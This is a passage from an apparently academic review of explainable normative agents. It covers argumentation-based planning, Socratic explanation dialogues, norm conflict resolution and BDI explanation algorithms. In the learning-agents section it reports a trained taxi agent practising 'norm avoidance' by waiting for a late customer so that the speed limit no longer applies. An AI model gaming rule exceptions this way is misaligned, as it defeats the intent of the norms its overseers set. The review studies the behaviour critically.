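It compares goals using a rule called the *democratic ordering*. Plan A's goals are at least as good as plan B's if, for every goal that only B reaches, A reaches a preferred goal that B does not. For example, if the agent preferred the report to the strike, a plan with the report and the certificate would beat one with the strike and the certificate.

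In the 2016 definition, dominance for norms ran in the opposite direction from dominance for goals, so the plan with more violations "dominated". The later version corrects this, so that breaking a minor norm is better than breaking a major one. One plan now norm-dominates another if, for every norm that only the first breaks, the second breaks a more important norm that the first does not.

Both rules depend on preferences, and the agent may not have enough of them to compare all its plans. In that case, it favors the plan that reaches more goals or breaks fewer norms.

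Shams and colleagues point out an odd consequence of looking at goals first. If two justified plans differ only in that one complies with an extra norm and the other reaches an extra goal, the agent picks the plan with the extra goal, even if it ranks the norm higher. A designer who dislikes this can reverse the two steps.

### The office example solved

The agent's two preferences settle two of the conflicts. The report defeats the office ban, and the interview duty defeats the meeting duty. The agent does not rank the strike against either the report or the meeting duty, so in each of those pairs the two defeat each other.

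In **plan 1**, the agent attends the meeting and reaches only the report goal. The strike and certificate goals attack the plan because it leaves them unmet. The agent can reject the strike goal by accepting the report goal, but nothing attacks the certificate goal. The certificate goal is therefore *in* under every labelling, and plan 1 is *out*.

This may seem harsh, since plan 1 is the only plan that breaks no norm. The agent misses the meeting in every plan that earns the certificate, but the method does not treat earning the certificate and attending the meeting as conflicting. If a colleague asked why the agent had not earned the certificate, it would have no goal or norm to cite.

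**Plan 2** adds the certificate, and the agent misses the meeting to attend the interview. The strike and the meeting duty attack this plan. The interview duty is *in* because the only argument against it is the meeting duty, which the agent ranks lower, so the meeting duty is *out*. That leaves the strike and the report, which give the framework two preferred labellings. In one of them the report is *in* and the strike is *out*, so the agent accepts no argument against plan 2, and one such labelling is enough to justify the plan.

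**Plan 3** reaches the same goals, but the agent also takes maternity leave and goes to the office despite the ban. The strike, the meeting duty and the office ban all attack the plan. Accepting the report removes the objections from the strike and the office ban, and the interview duty again removes the one from the meeting duty, so Plan 3 is justified too. The meeting ban may also conflict with the meeting duty, depending on the timing, but this does not affect the result.

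**Plan 4** replaces the report with the strike. The report and the meeting duty attack the plan. If the agent accepts the strike, the report is *out*, and the interview duty defeats the meeting duty as before. The strike, the certificate, the office ban, the meeting ban and the interview duty are all *in*, and so is plan 4.

The agent now compares plans 2, 3 and 4. Each reaches the certificate goal and one other, either the report or the strike. The agent has not ranked those two, so it counts the goals and finds a three-way tie. It then compares the norms each plan breaks. All three break the meeting duty, and plan 3 also breaks the office ban, so the agent rules out plan 3. Plans 2 and 4 tie as the best, and the agent may pick either at random.

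A developer can remove the tie by adding a single preference. If she ranks the strike above the report, the report can no longer defeat the strike, and plans 2 and 3 become unjustified. If she ranks the report above the strike, plan 4 becomes unjustified and plan 2 is the best. She can predict either result from the framework without running the agent.

### Explaining the plan by Socratic dialogue

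A set of labels would mean little to a colleague in the office, so Shams and colleagues turn it into a conversation. They use a game from Caminada and colleagues, who named its players Menexenus and Socrates. In one of Plato's dialogues, Socrates questions Menexenus about friendship until he contradicts himself. Menexenus defends a position in the game, and Socrates tries to show that it is inconsistent. The rules are as follows:

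- The defender begins by labelling an argument *in*.
- The questioner labels *out* an argument that attacks anything the defender has accepted so far. This amounts to asking, "You must reject this, but on what grounds?"
- The defender replies by labelling *in* an argument that attacks the one in question.
- The questioner cannot ask about the same argument twice, but the defender can give the same answer to different questions.
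- The questioner wins if the defender has no answer, or if the same argument ends up both *in* and *out*. The defender wins when the questioner has nothing left to ask.

Caminada and colleagues give a theorem that the defender can win a game about an argument if and only if that argument is *in* under some preferred labelling. One game won by the defender is enough to show this, so the colleague can see a complete demonstration that the plan is justified by following a short conversation instead of checking the whole framework.

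The game for plan 4 takes five moves:

1. The defender labels plan 4 *in*, which means that the plan is justified.
2. The questioner labels the report *out*, which asks why the agent did not submit the report.
3. The defender labels the strike *in*. The agent joined the strike, and the strike conflicts with the report.
4. The questioner labels the meeting duty *out*, which asks why the agent broke it.
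5. The defender labels the interview duty *in*. The agent complied with that duty, and it conflicts with the meeting duty.

The questioner now has no moves left. Only the report and the meeting duty attack plan 4, and they are also the only arguments that attack the strike. The meeting duty's attack on the interview duty fails because the agent ranks the interview higher.

Plan 1, however, is unjustified. If the defender labels it *in* and the questioner asks about the certificate, the defender has no reply and loses at once.

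The game also rules out the misleading excuse about maternity leave, because the preference that shaped the agent's decision also limits what the agent can say about it. The agent ranks the report above the office ban, so the ban does not defeat the report. The defender therefore cannot use the ban as an answer and can cite only the strike.

The defender has more choice in how to answer about the meeting. It could have cited the strike there too, since someone on strike attends no meetings. Both answers are true, and the game has no rule for choosing between them.

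### Why the agent always has an answer

The guarantee follows from how the agent builds its frameworks. Only two kinds of argument ever attack a plan: goals that it leaves unmet and norms that it breaks. The proof then takes three steps:

1. If a plan is *in*, every argument that attacks it is *out*. All its unmet goals and broken norms are therefore *out*.
2. An argument can only be *out* if something that is *in* attacks it. For each unmet goal and each broken norm, the agent has therefore accepted at least one argument that defeats it.
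3. That argument must be for a goal the agent reached or a norm it complied with. Plans attack nothing, and the goals it missed and the norms it broke are all *out*.

The agent can thus answer every "why not this goal?" and "why break this norm?" by naming another goal or norm that conflicts with the one in question. The proof also works in reverse, so if everything that attacks a plan is *out*, the plan is *in*. To justify a plan, the agent needs only an answer to each of those questions.

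Shams and colleagues also prove that a framework has at most one preferred labelling in which its plan is *in*, and that this labelling leaves no argument undecided. These properties help keep the agent's answers consistent, because it cannot defend the missing report and the missed meeting from contradictory points of view.

An agent that decides by argument can justify leaving suspect water running only if it finds that stopping the supply conflicts with something else it has accepted. The 2017 planner, which picks the plan with the highest total score, has no such requirement. It deducts the same 10 points whether the hospital needed the water or the agent forgot to stop the supply.

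### The first version

The method grew out of a slightly different one in *Argumentation-based Normative Practical Reasoning* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2015), which put all the agent's plans into a single framework and labelled it sceptically. One plan could attack another directly if it reached the same goals and broke only some of the norms the other broke.

Their example is an agent that wants a qualification and also wants to go on strike. If it uses company money to pay for the test, it must attend a meeting within two time units. If it attends the interview, it must not go to the meeting for three time units. It has five plans, and its choice depends on its ranking:

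- If it ranks the strike above the duty to attend the meeting, it goes on strike, earns the qualification and misses the meeting.
- If it ranks the duty above the ban, and the ban above the strike, it gives up the strike. It attends the meeting before the interview, earns the qualification and breaks no norm.

The 2015 dialogue has four types of move: *claim*, *why*, *because* and *concede*. In the striking agent's case, the proponent claims that the agent's plan is *in*. The opponent asks why, and the proponent answers that the meeting duty is *out*. The opponent asks why again, is told that the strike is *in*, and then concedes each point in turn. This dialogue is closer to how people argue than the Socratic game is, because the opponent openly accepts an answer before the conversation ends. But it leaves out the ranking that decided the outcome. Shams and colleagues acknowledged this gap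 and planned to fill it.

They also planned to try preferred labellings, which are more common in reasoning about action because they keep the agent's options open. The 2016 method used preferred labellings and gave each plan its own framework.

### Goals that last and conflicts that depend on timing

In the 2016 method, the agent reaches a goal if all the goal's facts are ever true at the same moment. Two goals conflict if they require opposite facts, even if the agent could achieve them at different times. The later version of Shams and colleagues' method gives each goal a start and an end, and the goal's facts have to hold throughout that period. For example, the hospital has to run from time 5 to time 8, and the camp has to be ready at time 15.

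This lets the agent take account of time in every type of conflict:

- **Two goals** conflict only if their periods overlap. A flood-control goal that needs the water off from 6 to 10 conflicts with the hospital, but one that needs it off from 9 does not.
- **A goal and an obligation** conflict if the required action would spoil the goal whenever the agent took it within the time allowed.
- **A goal and a prohibition** conflict if the forbidden action would bring about a fact that the goal needs, and that fact could arrive during the goal's period.

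The agent's duty to stop contaminated water can conflict with its goal of supplying the hospital, depending on when it tests the water. Detecting contamination and stopping the water each take one time unit. If the agent starts testing at time 5 and finds contamination, it must begin to stop the water at 6 or 7, so the supply ends at 7 or 8, which is too early for the hospital. If it starts testing at 14, the hospital will no longer need the water by the time the supply ends, so the agent can fulfil the duty and still achieve the goal.

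The new definitions also reveal a mistake in their worked example. Under these definitions, a goal and a prohibition conflict only if the forbidden action would produce something the goal needs. Shams and colleagues count the hospital as in conflict with the ban on stopping the water soon after building a shelter, but the hospital needs water, so a ban on cutting off the supply cannot harm it.

The best of the four plans compared is still the one that runs the hospital, organises the camp and breaks the ban, but for a different reason. The agent finishes the shelter at 14, so the ban runs from 14 to 17. It confirms the contamination at 15 and must begin to stop the water at 15 or 16, so it cannot keep both norms. The duty to stop the water excuses breaking the ban.

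The other three plans are unjustified. Two leave out the hospital although no goal or norm conflicts with it. In the third, the agent has an excuse for leaving contaminated water flowing because it is running the hospital. It then stops the water at time 15, just after finishing the shelter. This is far too late to satisfy the duty, so the agent has no excuse for breaking the ban.

The correction also overturns their result that ranking the ban above the hospital rules the hospital out. The two do not conflict, so the ranking changes nothing and the agent should still run the hospital. The mistake is in the example and does not affect the method. A reader can find it by hand because every attack has a stated condition and every action has a time.

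The later version has no dialogue. Shams and colleagues left it to future work to explain how the order of an agent's actions creates or removes a conflict. An agent using this version could tell the responders that it broke the ban because of the duty to stop contaminated water. It would need another type of answer to tell them that it could have kept both norms by testing the water earlier.

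## Objections to reasoning by argument and the designs that answer them

From the dialogue for plan 4, a colleague can learn why the agent dropped the report and missed the meeting, but not why it rejected plan 3, which is also justified. The agent rejected plan 3 because it breaks one more norm than plan 4, but the agent made that comparison after the arguments, and the dialogue contains only the arguments.

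### Why one justified plan beat another

The simplest fix is for the agent to report the comparison as well. A more thorough fix is to turn the comparison into an argument. The 2015 version of the method did this for some pairs of plans. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) does it for single actions.

Their agent is a robot that assists an elderly person. It has six possible actions and seven duties, and it scores each action on each duty from −2 (a serious violation) to 2 (a high degree of satisfaction). Suppose the robot has reminded a patient to take her medication and she has refused. It could warn her that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer now, or charge its battery. These options affect four of the duties:

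| Action | Staying ready for use | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot ranks actions with a list of ten clauses. Each clause sets a minimum difference for every duty, and one action beats another if it meets all the minimums in at least one clause. The clause that puts warning above charging requires an advantage of at least one point on preventing harm, and warning's advantage is two. This produces an argument that attacks charging. Another clause puts warning above notifying, which interferes more with the patient's autonomy. Nothing attacks warning, so the robot warns the patient. If someone asks why it did not charge its battery, it can cite the scores and the deciding clause.

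Liao and colleagues prove that an action is justified exactly when it can come first in the robot's ranking, so the arguments match the decision. However, the proof relies on a questionable assumption. The robot normally builds arguments only for actions that satisfy at least one duty, because all others are assumed to be worse. An action that affected no duty would therefore get no argument, yet under the robot's own clauses it would rank above charging, which scores −1 on preventing harm. None of the six actions is like this, so the proof holds for this example, but a designer who adds actions would need to check that the assumption is still safe.

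Ties remain when two clauses favour opposite actions, and Liao and colleagues accept that the robot then has no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. The office agent is in the same position with plans 2 and 4, and the faithful explanation is that it picked one at random. This objection therefore has a good answer whenever the agent had a reason for its choice.

### Generating every plan first

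Shams and colleagues' agent considers all its plans before it acts. With ten possible actions at each of ten steps, there are ten billion sequences, although a good planner can discard many of them early. In the 2017 design, the agent must also plan again from the current state if something interrupts a plan, possibly with new goals and norms.

Much of this effort goes into finding the best plan and is not needed to justify a good one. To justify a plan, the agent needs to know which norms the plan activates and which goals are feasible. A single plan that reaches a goal shows that the goal is feasible, though showing that a goal is infeasible can still take an exhaustive search. An agent could therefore stop at the first plan it can justify, as long as it does not claim that the plan is the best.

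Another option is to build arguments about a plan after an ordinary planner has found it. *Argument Schemes for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2020) does this for a puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks. The follow-up, *Argument Schemes and Dialogue for Explainable Planning* (Mahesar and Parsons, 2021), adds a dialogue in which the user can question each part of the plan. In the 2021 example, block A starts on B, which is on C, and the planner has to put C on A and leave B on the table. It moves A and then B to the table, then puts C on A.

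If the user asks how the planner could move A first, the answer is that A was on B and had nothing on top of it. If she asks how A came to be on the table, the answer is that same move. A summary argument then goes through the whole plan, from the first state to the last, to show that it solves the problem. The user can accept these arguments only if the plan is valid, so they are a useful check on the planner.

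These arguments explain why a plan works, but not why the planner chose it. Suppose the plan had moved A to the table, put it back on B, and moved it to the table again before continuing. Every step would still be possible and the plan would still reach the goal, so the same kinds of argument would support it. The arguments also don't account for norms. In the office example, they could show how plan 4 earns the certificate but not why the agent missed the meeting.

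### Where the priorities come from

The office agent's choice depends on preferences that somebody gave it. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Al-Abdulkarim (2016), in *Computational Modelling of Practical Reasoning Using Transition Diagrams*, trace such preferences to values. In their argument scheme, an agent should perform an action in the current circumstances because it will lead to new circumstances, achieve a goal and promote a value. For example, the agent should join the strike because this promotes solidarity, or submit the report because this promotes reliability. Which argument wins depends on the *audience*, the person or group whose ranking of values applies.

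Ranking values instead of individual goals and norms can reduce the number of preferences a designer has to supply. Ten goals and norms make 45 pairs that could conflict, while four values make only six. But a ranking of values cannot settle every dispute, because an argument fails for every audience if the agent has its facts wrong or cannot perform the action.

Somebody still has to rank the values and decide which goals promote them. Atkinson and colleagues put the links between goals and values in a separate logic program, so that people can dispute them, and treat the ranking as a matter of choice. This makes the priorities easier to find and criticise, but it also creates a new way to mislead people. If the agent joined the strike because its designer ranked solidarity first, and then defended the strike to a colleague using her own ranking, it might give her a good justification without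 faithfully explaining why it joined.

Liao and colleagues' robot learns its priorities from ethicists' judgments about which of two actions is preferable, using only cases on which the ethicists agree. A program starts with clauses whose minimums are so low that every action counts as preferable to every other. It then raises selected minimums until the clauses reject every wrong answer but still accept every right one. The ethicists don't have to write a general ranking, which may be hard when the importance of a duty depends on the situation.

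A developer can read the resulting clauses, which can be surprising. The clause that puts warning above charging sets its minimum for autonomy at −4, the largest possible loss on a scale from −2 to 2, so a small reduction in harm can outweigh any loss of autonomy. Liao and colleagues explain the decision by saying that preventing harm to degree 1 outweighs violating autonomy to degree 1, which could give the impression that a more serious violation would have changed the result. A developer would want to know which cases led to this clause, but the robot's explanations don't connect clauses to cases, and Liao and colleagues left that for future work. They also expect agents that can argue for their actions to earn more trust, but did not test this with people.

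### Norms that change and multiply

As people add norms, the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of norms. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (Joyce, 2020) treats resolving these conflicts as a graph-colouring problem. Each norm is a point, and a line joins any two norms that conflict. For example, a shop worker must answer the phone immediately but must also serve customers at the till from 10 to 11, so a line joins those two duties. The program colours the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. All norms of one colour are therefore compatible, and the program keeps the norms whose colour scores best under a policy such as "newer norms first" or "norms from higher authorities first".

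Joyce proves that the norms kept always form an admissible set. This guarantee is weak, because every conflict in the graph is a mutual attack, so any compatible set of norms can defend itself. It matters more for explanation that the agent can say why it dropped a norm. In the basic version it sometimes can't, because a norm may have a colour the program didn't choose without conflicting with any norm it kept. An improved version goes back and adds every such norm. Each norm still left out conflicts with at least one that was kept, so the agent always has a conflict to cite. But the program chooses whole colours, so the norm the agent cites may be less important than the one it dropped.

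Joyce tested both versions on randomly generated conflicts among 16 norms, with ten trials for each number of conflicts from 1 to 240 (counting each direction of a conflict separately). Both kept more norms than a method that dropped conflicting norms at random. When they chose the colour with the most norms, they kept about as many as an earlier method that looked for the largest compatible set. Joyce also reports that they kept fewer than a method based on preferred extensions. These two results are inconsistent, because a preferred extension is a compatible set and so cannot be larger than the largest one. One of the curves probably has the wrong label or measures something else.

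Joyce also proposes *curtailment*, which limits a norm instead of dropping it. For example, a duty to work from 9 to 5 and a duty to take lunch from 12 to 1 become a duty to work from 9 to 12 and from 1 to 5. This would help a teammate because the agent could tell her when the weaker norm still applies. Joyce did not test the versions that use curtailment.

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, deal with a person who keeps changing her instructions. Karli tells an assistant not to share her medical records. Later she says that it may tell her husband about her prescriptions, and later still that it must tell her children about her health. The assistant handles conflicts as follows:

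- A later permission makes an exception to an earlier, broader ban.
- A later ban cancels an earlier permission that falls entirely within it.
- A ban narrower than a permission makes an exception to it, whichever came first.
- If a ban and a permission only partly overlap, the ban wins where they do.

Anything Karli has not permitted stays forbidden. The assistant checks these rules before it carries out a plan, so a new instruction takes effect without anyone rewriting the old ones.

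Olson and colleagues tested the rules in a chatbot on 1,536 synthetic dialogues that covered every combination of conflicts in their template, and the chatbot answered all of them correctly. In one dialogue, Plato says that he likes juice and soda, forbids the chatbot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then permits it to share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes, and the chatbot correctly replies that it can't say.

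This is strong evidence for the rules but covers only a small part of the problem. The test involved one kind of action, sharing preferences, and the chatbot considered one person's norms at a time. The chatbot treats an obligation such as "You must tell my children" only as permission to answer when they ask, and never tells them unprompted. The design uses rules with exceptions instead of a full argumentation framework, so it cannot show that the agent broke one duty to keep another. The chatbot also refuses without giving a reason. It could cite the ban that blocked its answer, but that would reveal to Socrates something that Plato may want to keep private.

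### Agents that learn

Many agents learn what to do by trial and error, without plans written in advance. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) uses arguments to train such an agent. The main example is a self-driving taxi that earns points for delivering passengers. After each action, a "judge" program decides whether the taxi has broken a norm, using arguments from models of interested parties such as the taxi company and the police.

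Suppose the taxi stops on a city road, where stopping is forbidden. The company's model supplies the argument that taxis may stop for passengers, which attacks the ban. The police model supplies the argument that a parking space is nearby, which attacks the exception. The ban therefore stands and the judge records a violation.

The taxi learns how many points and how many norm violations to expect from each action. It first keeps the actions with the fewest expected violations and then picks the one with the most points. In one example, stopping on the road to collect a passenger is worth 100 points but breaks a norm. Driving on to a parking space is worth 40 points at 30 km/h, 60 at 50 km/h and 80 at 70 km/h. Because 70 km/h is over the speed limit, the taxi drives to the parking space at 50 km/h.

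Alcaraz tested the design on a ten-by-ten grid with three norms, two stakeholders and two million training steps, which took about ten minutes on an ordinary processor. The trained taxi scored 77 points, compared with a maximum of 79 without breaking a norm. In a variant that removed the time penalty before a pickup, it reached the maximum of 140.5 and broke no norm. But it did so by waiting until evening, when a late customer would create an exception to the speed limit. Alcaraz calls this *norm avoidance* and proposes ways to reduce it.

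In cases of norm avoidance, the arguments can faithfully explain which norms applied, but they cannot explain the agent's choice on their own. Alcaraz suggests removing the arguments after training, when the system no longer needs them, to protect the stakeholders' private information, and reconnecting them if an investigator needs to examine an accident. If the investigator asked why the taxi was driving fast that evening, the arguments would correctly show that the speed limit did not apply because the customer was late. They would not show why the taxi had waited for that exception, because the reason is in the learned numbers.

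The thesis also presents an algorithm that learns exceptions to a norm from records of behaviour. With it, designers would not have to think of every exception, although someone must still supply the norm.

### One agent in a predictable world

Shams and colleagues' method plans for one agent whose actions have known effects. In the office example, the agent is certain to earn the certificate if it pays the fee, takes the test and attends the interview. A real applicant might fail the test, and the method could then explain why the agent planned to miss the meeting, but not whether the certificate was worth the risk.

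Atkinson and colleagues account for other people by reasoning about joint actions, in which the result of the agent's action depends on what everyone else does. They treat chance as another participant, called "nature". A teammate can therefore challenge an assumption about what others will do. Their earlier scheme covered only the next step, while the later version also covers what may become possible or unavoidable after it. As of 2016, they had not yet expressed the whole process in a single formal system or re-evaluated it on their earlier applications in law and medicine.

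Alcaraz avoids arguments about probability by having the judge consider only what happened, while the taxi learns from experience how likely each result is. This simplifies the arguments but leaves out the taxi's estimate of the risk.

An agent can also be unsure about the present. Liao and colleagues give their robot a second set of arguments about what to believe. If its sensors report that the battery is both low and fully charged, and the robot knows that the battery is behaving abnormally, it rejects the "fully charged" reading. A developer who asks why the robot believed its battery was low can then see which reading it rejected and why.

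### Whether people judge arguments as the theory predicts

In abstract argumentation theory, an argument whose attacker is defeated is as acceptable as one that was never attacked. A 2010 study by Rahwan and colleagues, which *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation* (2017) summarises, tested this with ten short dialogues, including one whose first argument relied on the premise that Louis had applied the brake and the brake was not faulty. Participants believed the first argument less after a second argument defeated it. Their belief rose when a third argument defeated the second, but stayed significantly below its original level.

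This could be a problem for the Socratic dialogue, which raises and answers every objection to a plan. A colleague who hears good answers to two objections may still be less confident in the plan than if nobody had raised them. The study used simple dialogues rather than an agent's plans, so this remains a prediction.

Later studies compared people's judgements with several rules for accepting arguments. Participants do poorly with abstract diagrams, so the technical report of *Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) recommends giving the arguments real content. It found that the grounded rule and CF2 predicted people's answers best. The grounded rule accepts only what even a cautious person must accept, while CF2 is more permissive about loops of mutually attacking arguments.

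*SCF2* (2019) compares two of these studies and reports that in both, CF2 predicted people's judgements significantly better than the preferred rule, which Shams and colleagues use. The grounded rule did poorly in one study and well in the other. People also differed in when they marked an argument "undecided". Of 49 participants whose answers the researchers analysed, 22 did so whenever they saw a reason for doubt, and 27 did not.

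A colleague who reasons like the 22 might reject the defence of plan 4, because nothing ranks the strike above the report. The studies do not show that she would, because they tested which arguments people accept, not whether people think an agent acted acceptably. But a designer should not assume that a colleague will find a plan justified just because it is justified under the theory.

### Computational cost and how to test whether the approach scales

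The computation needed to reason by argument depends heavily on the rule for accepting arguments. Alcaraz applied the grounded rule to 2,000 arguments with 13,000 attacks in an average of 6 milliseconds. Determining whether any preferred labelling accepts a given argument is much harder, and the known methods take exponential time in the worst case. *System Descriptions of the First International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation* (2015) describes a solver that considered every combination of arguments and ran out of memory with more than twenty. The grounded rule is fast, but it would leave the office agent with no justified plan.

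In practice, the number of plans is likely to become a problem for Shams and colleagues before labelling does, because each plan has its own small framework. The largest in the office example has eight arguments: one for the plan, three for the goals and four for the norms.

Checking whether an explanation will last is also computationally hard. *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023) calls an explanation stable if it still explains the conclusion when further elements are added. In its example, a firm is insolvent but has a credit licence. The explanation for why it may not engage in credit activity is stable, but the explanation for why it may is not. A teammate would benefit from knowing whether an explanation is stable before relying on it. Deciding this is co-NP-complete, so one counterexample is enough to show that an explanation is unstable, but no known method can always confirm stability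 quickly.

Long dialogues may become a problem for people sooner than for computers. Each unmet goal or broken norm adds at least one question and one answer, so defending a plan with thirty of them takes at least 61 moves. The agent would need to select the few goals and norms that matter to the listener.

None of these tests combines many plans, many norms and frequent change. A convincing test would use a realistic task, such as coordinating an earthquake response, with dozens of goals and hundreds of norms that people revise while the agent works. Researchers could compare an agent that considers every plan, an agent that stops at the first plan it can justify, and an ordinary planner with arguments added afterwards. As the task grew, they would measure how long each took to act and to answer questions, how much better the best plan was than the one it chose, and how many dropped goals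 and broken norms it could not explain. If the agent that stops early stayed fast and could still answer nearly every question, the approach would scale, but it would no longer guarantee the best plan.

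## Explaining an action from the agent's beliefs, goals and preferences

Many agents never compare complete plans. A BDI agent, for example, usually picks a ready-made plan from a library whenever it adopts a goal, based on its current beliefs. Its reasons for an action are the goal it was pursuing, the beliefs that made the plan usable and whatever made it prefer that plan to the others. If the program stores these reasons, it can report them when someone asks "Why did you do that?"

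### The case for explaining agents as people explain themselves

Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, start from the work of Bertram Malle, who studied how people explain their own behaviour. Malle identifies three types of reason:

- **Desires:** what the person wanted ("I wanted coffee").
- **Beliefs:** what the person took to be true ("Ann was out").
- **Valuings:** what the person liked or disliked about an action or its outcome ("The shop's coffee is better").

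A BDI agent has beliefs and goals, and its designer can add valuings as preferences between plans. Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues built such preferences into plan selection in an earlier paper, *No Pizza for You*. The agent can therefore explain its decisions using the same beliefs, goals and preferences that it used to make them. Listeners already know these terms, and Winikoff and colleagues cite experiments in which people used beliefs and desires to explain robots' actions too.

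This argument assumes only that a stored goal plays the same role in the agent's choice as a desire does in a person's, not that the agent wants anything in the human sense.

### Goal-plan trees

A goal-plan tree sets out the ways in which an agent can achieve a goal. The goal is at the top and divides into smaller goals until every branch ends in actions. In the main example, the agent is in the position of Jo, an academic who needs coffee while visiting another university:

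- **Get coffee** (choose one)
  - **Kitchen coffee**, if a staff card is available: get a card (its own or a colleague's), go to the kitchen, get the coffee.
  - **Office coffee**, if Ann is in her office: go there, get a coffee pod, make the coffee.
  - **Shop coffee**, if the agent has money: go to the shop, pay, get the coffee.

Actions have preconditions and effects, as in the earthquake example. The designer also labels each of the three coffee options with its quality, cost and distance. The kitchen's coffee is bad but free, Ann's is good and free, and the shop's is very good but expensive.

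Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, distinguishes five types of goal. An *all* goal requires every branch in any order, and a *seq* goal requires every branch in a fixed order. The other three require only one branch:

- ***One*:** the agent can choose any branch whose condition holds.
- ***Sone*:** the agent takes the first branch, in a fixed order, whose condition holds.
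- ***Xone*:** the conditions exclude each other, so at most one branch is ever available.

### Six reasons for fetching a staff card

Suppose the agent fetches its own staff card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. It could have borrowed a colleague's card, and it had money for the shop, but Ann was out. Someone asks, "Why did you fetch your own card?" Winikoff's algorithm collects reasons from the tree and the trace as follows:

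1. **Goals.** It takes every goal above the action, except those that required a choice of one branch. "I wanted kitchen coffee" makes "I wanted coffee" redundant.
2. **Preconditions.** It takes the preconditions of the action and of everything the agent did before it, but drops any that an earlier step was bound to bring about. An agent that has just walked to the shop need not add that it was at the shop.
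3. **Conditions on the branches taken.** These had to hold for the agent to reach the action.
4. **Conditions that ruled out other branches.** For a *one* goal, it takes every condition that failed. For a *sone* goal, it takes only those of branches earlier in the order. For an *xone* goal it takes none, because the chosen branch's condition already excludes the rest.
5. **Preferences.** If a *one* goal had other branches that the agent could have taken, it reports that the agent preferred the branch it took.

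This produces six factors:

| Factor | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee. | the goal above the action |
| I had my own card. | the action's precondition, and the condition on its branch |
| A staff card was available. | the condition on the kitchen branch |
| Ann was not in her office. | the failed condition on the office branch |
| I preferred using my own card to using a colleague's. | the choice of card |
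| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. | the choice of coffee |

The last factor is surprising if the agent cares most about quality. The version in *Why Bad Coffee?* can use the labels on the options to explain that the kitchen was cheaper and closer. It can also explain that the agent took one action to make a later one possible, such as paying to get coffee.

That version also covers failed attempts. If Ann leaves for a meeting before the agent arrives, the agent goes to the shop and explains that it tried to get coffee from her office but failed. Similarly, if the interviewer cancelled in the office example, the agent could describe its attempt as well as its original plan. The algorithm runs in linear time, so explaining an action adds little computation even when the tree is large.

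### How many reasons to give

Earlier researchers kept answers short by fixing their form in advance. In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues compared three patterns for an agent that cooks pancakes: the goal directly above the action, the belief that enabled the action, and the next goal or action. Asked why it heated the pan, the agent might say, respectively, that it wanted to cook pancakes, that the batter was ready, or that it was about to pour the batter.

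Thirty people, ten for each pattern, rated explanations of 11 actions. Explanations that gave the goal above the action were rated slightly higher on average, but the best pattern depended on the action. When participants chose their own explanations from the tree, every action seemed to need at least one element besides that goal. Giving a single, fixed reason is therefore not enough, at least for this recipe.

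These patterns also leave out preferences. In a survey about the coffee example, Winikoff and colleagues asked 109 people to rank five explanations, including one that gave only the goal and the enabling beliefs, as Harbers had proposed. People ranked it below one that combined a valuing with beliefs and one that compared the chosen coffee with each alternative. *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) uses a scenario in which a phone assistant unexpectedly buys a bus ticket for a user who normally walks or cycles home. The odds that participants would prefer an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included a valuing. They liked the combination of beliefs and valuings best.

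The surveys are good evidence that people want to hear about preferences. Participants judged written explanations of everyday choices, so the surveys do not show that teammates would work better with an agent that gave such explanations.

### Naming the alternative

If six reasons are too many and one is too few, the person's question can determine which to keep. In 2026, Winikoff extended the algorithm to contrastive questions, "Why did you do X instead of F?" It begins with the full answer and removes three things:

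- goals and conditions that apply to both X and F;
- preconditions of actions before X, because someone who asks about X presumably accepts what came earlier;
- choices that the agent made before the routes to X and F separated.

Suppose someone asks the agent, "Why did you fetch your own card instead of a colleague's?" Either card would have led to kitchen coffee, so the agent does not need to mention the goal, Ann's absence or the shop. It can answer with the remaining two of the six factors, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

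People often don't name an alternative when they ask why an agent did something. The algorithm then finds every valid foil (an action the agent could have taken to start a different branch) and combines the answers for all of them. For the action of getting its own card, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, going to Ann's office and going to the shop. The contrast with the shop includes all six factors, so in this case the questioner gets a shorter answer only if she names the alternative.

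Winikoff compared the lengths of full and contrastive answers for each action and each valid foil in 1,000 random trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, to resemble the tree for making pancakes. As full answers grew beyond about ten factors, the median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length. This makes sense because a full answer collects reasons from the top of the tree down, while a contrastive answer starts where the two routes separate. He also found that contrastive answers were much shorter on two trees from a programming competition, one for controlling a lift and one for logistics.

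The test shows that contrastive answers remain short in large trees, but a short answer can still address the wrong contrast. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I did this because I have a spatula." This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake, but someone who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was ready. Participants in his survey preferred the full answer, which included that reason.

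### Explaining actions from a program's log

The coffee agent acts once in a world that hardly changes. Real agents repeat actions and revise their beliefs, so a list of reasons without times can be confusing. *AgentSpeaX*, by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore attaches a time to each reason. In its example, a cleaning robot finds no garbage at step 1, moves on, and picks some up at step 2. The explanation includes both the belief that there was no garbage and the belief that there was, which would contradict each other without the times. The explanation program works, but the researchers converted the robot's log into the required format by hand.

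AgentSpeaX is also stricter about reporting preferences. Jason, a widely used programming language for BDI agents, takes the first usable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. When a plan is chosen this way, AgentSpeaX explains why the earlier plans were unusable, and it reports a preference only if it has a record of one.

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, also work from the log, but look for the event that made the expected action impossible. In their main example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. Ex-Plan finds the answer in four steps:

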